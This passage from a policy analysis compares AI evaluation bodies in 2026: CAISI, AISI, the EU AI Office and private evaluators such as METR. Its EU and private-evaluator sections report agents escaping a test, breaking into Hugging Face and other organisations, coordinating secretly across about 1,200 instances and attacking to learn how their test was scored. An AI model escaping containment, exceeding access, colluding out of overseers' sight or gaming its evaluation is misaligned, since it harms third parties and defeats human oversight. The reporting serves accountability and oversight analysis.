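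The reason for the controls is also in some doubt. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, citing the news agency UPI, says they followed a dispute involving Anthropic's models and the Pentagon. If that dispute was the main reason, even an excellent technical assessment would have had little effect on the decision.

### What CAISI lost that money could not buy

CAISI's other problems in 2026 came mostly from the US government. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a republished Wall Street Journal article from June, and AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) both rely partly on unnamed officials, but the main events are not in dispute.

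| 2026 | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| April | Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the director's job after four days | The White House |
| May | CAISI took down its announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI | White House officials |
| June | CAISI stopped publishing its assessments of models | Administration officials, including the national cyber director |
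| About July | Fall, who replaced Burns, resigned after three months | Fall, for reasons the Commerce Department did not give |
| Autumn | CAISI officials received a request to report informally to a White House office | Not known |

An extra $74 million would not have prevented the first three of these. Some officials attributed Burns's removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, his former employer. A larger budget might even have made the White House more anxious to choose the director itself. Fall's resignation is harder to explain. He may have left because of the centre's small budget, its lack of influence or something unrelated to the job.

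CAISI stopped publishing because control of testing changed. President Trump's order of 2 June told the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models carry out cyberattacks. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials then told CAISI to stop publishing while the government carried out the order. According to Hindustan Times, some people in the administration resented this because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

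There is a reasonable argument for some secrecy. A detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help attackers, and the NSA can use intelligence that a civilian centre may not see. But CAISI's reports also covered subjects that have little to do with secret intelligence, such as how Chinese models compare with American ones.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, made this point to Cairncross and the president's science adviser in a letter of 26 June. He praised the NSA's expertise, then cited CAISI's published findings of security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as a reason to let the centre keep publishing where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He did not ask for money, and granting his request would have cost almost nothing. In August, members of Congress also began asking why the reports had stopped. On 8 November, five months after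 the instruction, AP reported that CAISI was still not publishing.

Such decisions can cause a staff shortage as well as worsen one. CAISI pays less than industry, so it has to attract researchers with interesting work, early access to models and the chance to influence policy. A ban on publishing and repeated changes of director make its jobs less attractive, and the centre has lost staff. If Congress doubled CAISI's budget under these conditions, part of the money could go unspent.

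Critics told AP that, because of CAISI's informal link to the White House, officials might alter or tone down its findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that a centre closer to the president would have more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI could end up with both a larger budget and less freedom to report what it finds.

The public also can't easily tell whether the new arrangements work. CAISI still evaluates models internally. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in early November the administration declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework. It had reached an agreement over them in September with a non-profit that sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The classified process may be testing models more thoroughly than CAISI did, or it may hardly be testing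 them at all.

### Britain gets the credit

AI developers usually publish a safety report with a new model, and some of these reports name the outside bodies that found faults in it. Transformer compared OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 with Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable, and wrote that both list several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This is the most direct comparison available of what the two bodies produce, but it is one outlet's reading and would need checking against the reports before being used in a budget submission.

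Even if the count is right, CAISI may have found flaws that don't appear in the developer's report, because the developer decides what to include. CAISI may have reported a flaw in confidence or asked the company not to mention it, particularly in a year when the administration was trying to keep its findings private. A count of flaws also gives little indication of how serious each one was.

Even so, resources explain this episode better than they explain the others. AISI has several times CAISI's money and staff, and finding ways round a model's safeguards takes patient work by many people. An AISI study in July 2026 used 122 test runs. If one person needed half a day to read the log of each run, reading all 122 would take 61 working days, or about three months, not counting the time needed to build the test, repeat doubtful runs and write up the results. A body with a hundred technical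 staff can spare someone for this, but a much smaller one may have to drop an evaluation of another model.

AISI's connections probably matter too, and they cost very little. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, and AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has also advised the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 AISI appointed GCHQ's chief AI officer as its interim director. CAISI also has highly regarded staff, including Paul Christiano, but in the same period the White House removed CAISI's director and left the centre out of the section on AI threats in a national security memo. If the Treasury had cut AISI's budget to CAISI's level, AISI would have found fewer flaws, but ministers would probably still have listened to it more than the White House listened to CAISI.

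More money did not give AISI power over the companies. Its budget let it find flaws in Anthropic's models, but only a law could have required Anthropic to fix them before launch or to hand over the model it reportedly withheld in September 2026.

### The AI Office's first four months

In the spring of 2026, the AI Office's full powers had not yet taken effect. After the news about Mythos, a Polish member of the European Parliament, Piotr Müller, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on such models. According to Agence Europe, Virkkunen replied that most of the Office's safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. She added that companies would have to provide information, and access to models where necessary, once the Office's full powers began in August.

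Anthropic had meanwhile offered Mythos access to ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency that supports the Commission. The AI Office could also ask for access, but could not require it until 2 August. Even with the 160 staff that Pour Demain recommended, it would have had to wait until then unless Anthropic agreed.

The Office used its new powers quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the Office's first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after the powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that must be too late, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported them on 26 August. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

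The requests went to two groups of companies. Developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they secure their models, whether outsiders evaluate them and how they monitor their use after release. The second, larger group had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. These companies had to provide the summaries and explain how they comply with copyright law.

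Companies have good reason to answer, because Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million for ignoring a request. Mondaq reports this maximum correctly, but Christoph gives it as 1 per cent or €7.5 million.

The hardest case so far concerns the summer's security incidents, in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models got into the systems of three other organisations. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public. They later handed over documents voluntarily. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the AI Office had found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Virkkunen has confirmed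 that the Office sent requests about security to leading developers, but did not name them. One question was whether the developers' models run in environments the models cannot break out of.

The main obstacle in this case may be legal. The Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think this exemption could put the incidents outside the Office's authority. The Commission could reply that developers of powerful models must manage their models' risks, and that a break-in at another company is not confined to a laboratory. Its argument would be stronger for any model that was already on sale when it escaped. More staff could help the Office prepare its case but could not change what the Act covers.

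By early December the Commission had not announced any fine under these rules. This seems normal compared with the Digital Services Act, which began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months, but its early cases brought no fines in the first year, and it did not fine X until December 2025. The team handling those cases was larger than the AI Office's and had colleagues with years of experience in competition cases. If that team needed two years, a lack of staff is a poor explanation for the absence of a fine after four months.

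Staffing is more likely to affect what happens next, because sending a request takes far less work than checking the reply. Suppose that 30 companies answer and that each answer keeps two people busy for three weeks. That adds up to 180 weeks of work. If ten of the 71 people in the enforcing units did nothing else, they would need 18 weeks, so replies that arrived at the end of September would keep them occupied until early February. (The figures for each reply are invented.)

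New cases will arrive in the meantime, and the Office cannot control how many. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes one tool for employees of AI companies to report illegal conduct confidentially and another for members of the public. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain about its developer.

If an answer is inadequate, the Office can evaluate the model itself, which takes scarcer skills than reading documents. It can call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which the Commission appointed by June 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The panel has more members than the safety unit has staff, but its members are advisers, not full-time employees. The Commission also faced criticism in Europe in October over the pace and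 resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk. The critics' case will be stronger if the Office leaves complete answers unread for months, or has grounds to evaluate a model and nobody free to do it. No case of either had become public by December.

### Private evaluators as a substitute

Private bodies could do some of the testing if public ones are short of staff. For example, the non-profit METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face and published its findings on 26 August 2026, about six weeks after the attack. It found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly aimed at working out how the agents' test was scored. CAISI could not release a similar account because it was under instructions not to publish its assessments.

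The companies have since promised outsiders a bigger role. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who are outside experts that work inside a developer and can observe it continuously. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, the companies that signed the voluntary White House accord agreed to work with "independent auditors", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

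A private evaluator can start work without waiting for a government budget, and can hire without civil service pay scales or nationality rules. An evaluator embedded in a company can also see a model during training, whereas AISI and CAISI usually see it shortly before release. If developers pay for the evaluators, governments save money. Even a well-funded public body might learn more from a good embedded evaluator than from another month of its own tests.

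The main objection is that the companies control the arrangement. METR could not have described the agents' messages and reasoning without records that OpenAI largely controlled. AP points out that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and choose to do without their evaluations. An evaluator who expects to need access again has a reason to be tactful. METR's findings were still embarrassing for OpenAI, and that incentive does not mean METR softened them. But OpenAI agreed to the investigation after the attack was public, and a company with an undisclosed problem might not invite outside evaluators.

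Public bodies have much the same weakness where testing is voluntary, as AISI discovered with Anthropic. But a legislature can give a public body the right to demand access, as the EU has done. It could give private evaluators the same right, though it would then have to decide who chooses the evaluators and who may see their findings.

Private evaluators may not have enough capacity either. Josh Gottheimer, the New Jersey Democrat behind the bill for compulsory NSA reviews, said in November that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. He was defending his own bill, but his point about clearances is hard to dispute, because a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may depend on classified knowledge. Private and public evaluators also hire from the same small group of people, so companies that expand embedded evaluation could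 make it harder for AISI or the AI Office to fill vacancies.

The White House has considered combining the two. Scott Kupor, vice-chair of the president's Super Intelligence Force, suggested in October that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and take enforcement action. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* quotes him as saying that the government was not "just going to sit around and wait" for companies to report on themselves. Officials who want to verify an audit need people who can repeat some of the tests. A month later, the administration had still not said how it would monitor the companies' promises under the accord.

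Under the draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan, developers would have to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The bill's sponsors could also stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors, as the Gujarat audit experiment did. CAISI could assign the auditors and pay them from a fund to which all developers contribute.

CAISI would also need standards for judging audits. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told AP that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even when they book a flight. An auditor who checks only that the agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Without such standards, two licensed auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same agent, and CAISI would have no agreed basis for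 deciding which was right.
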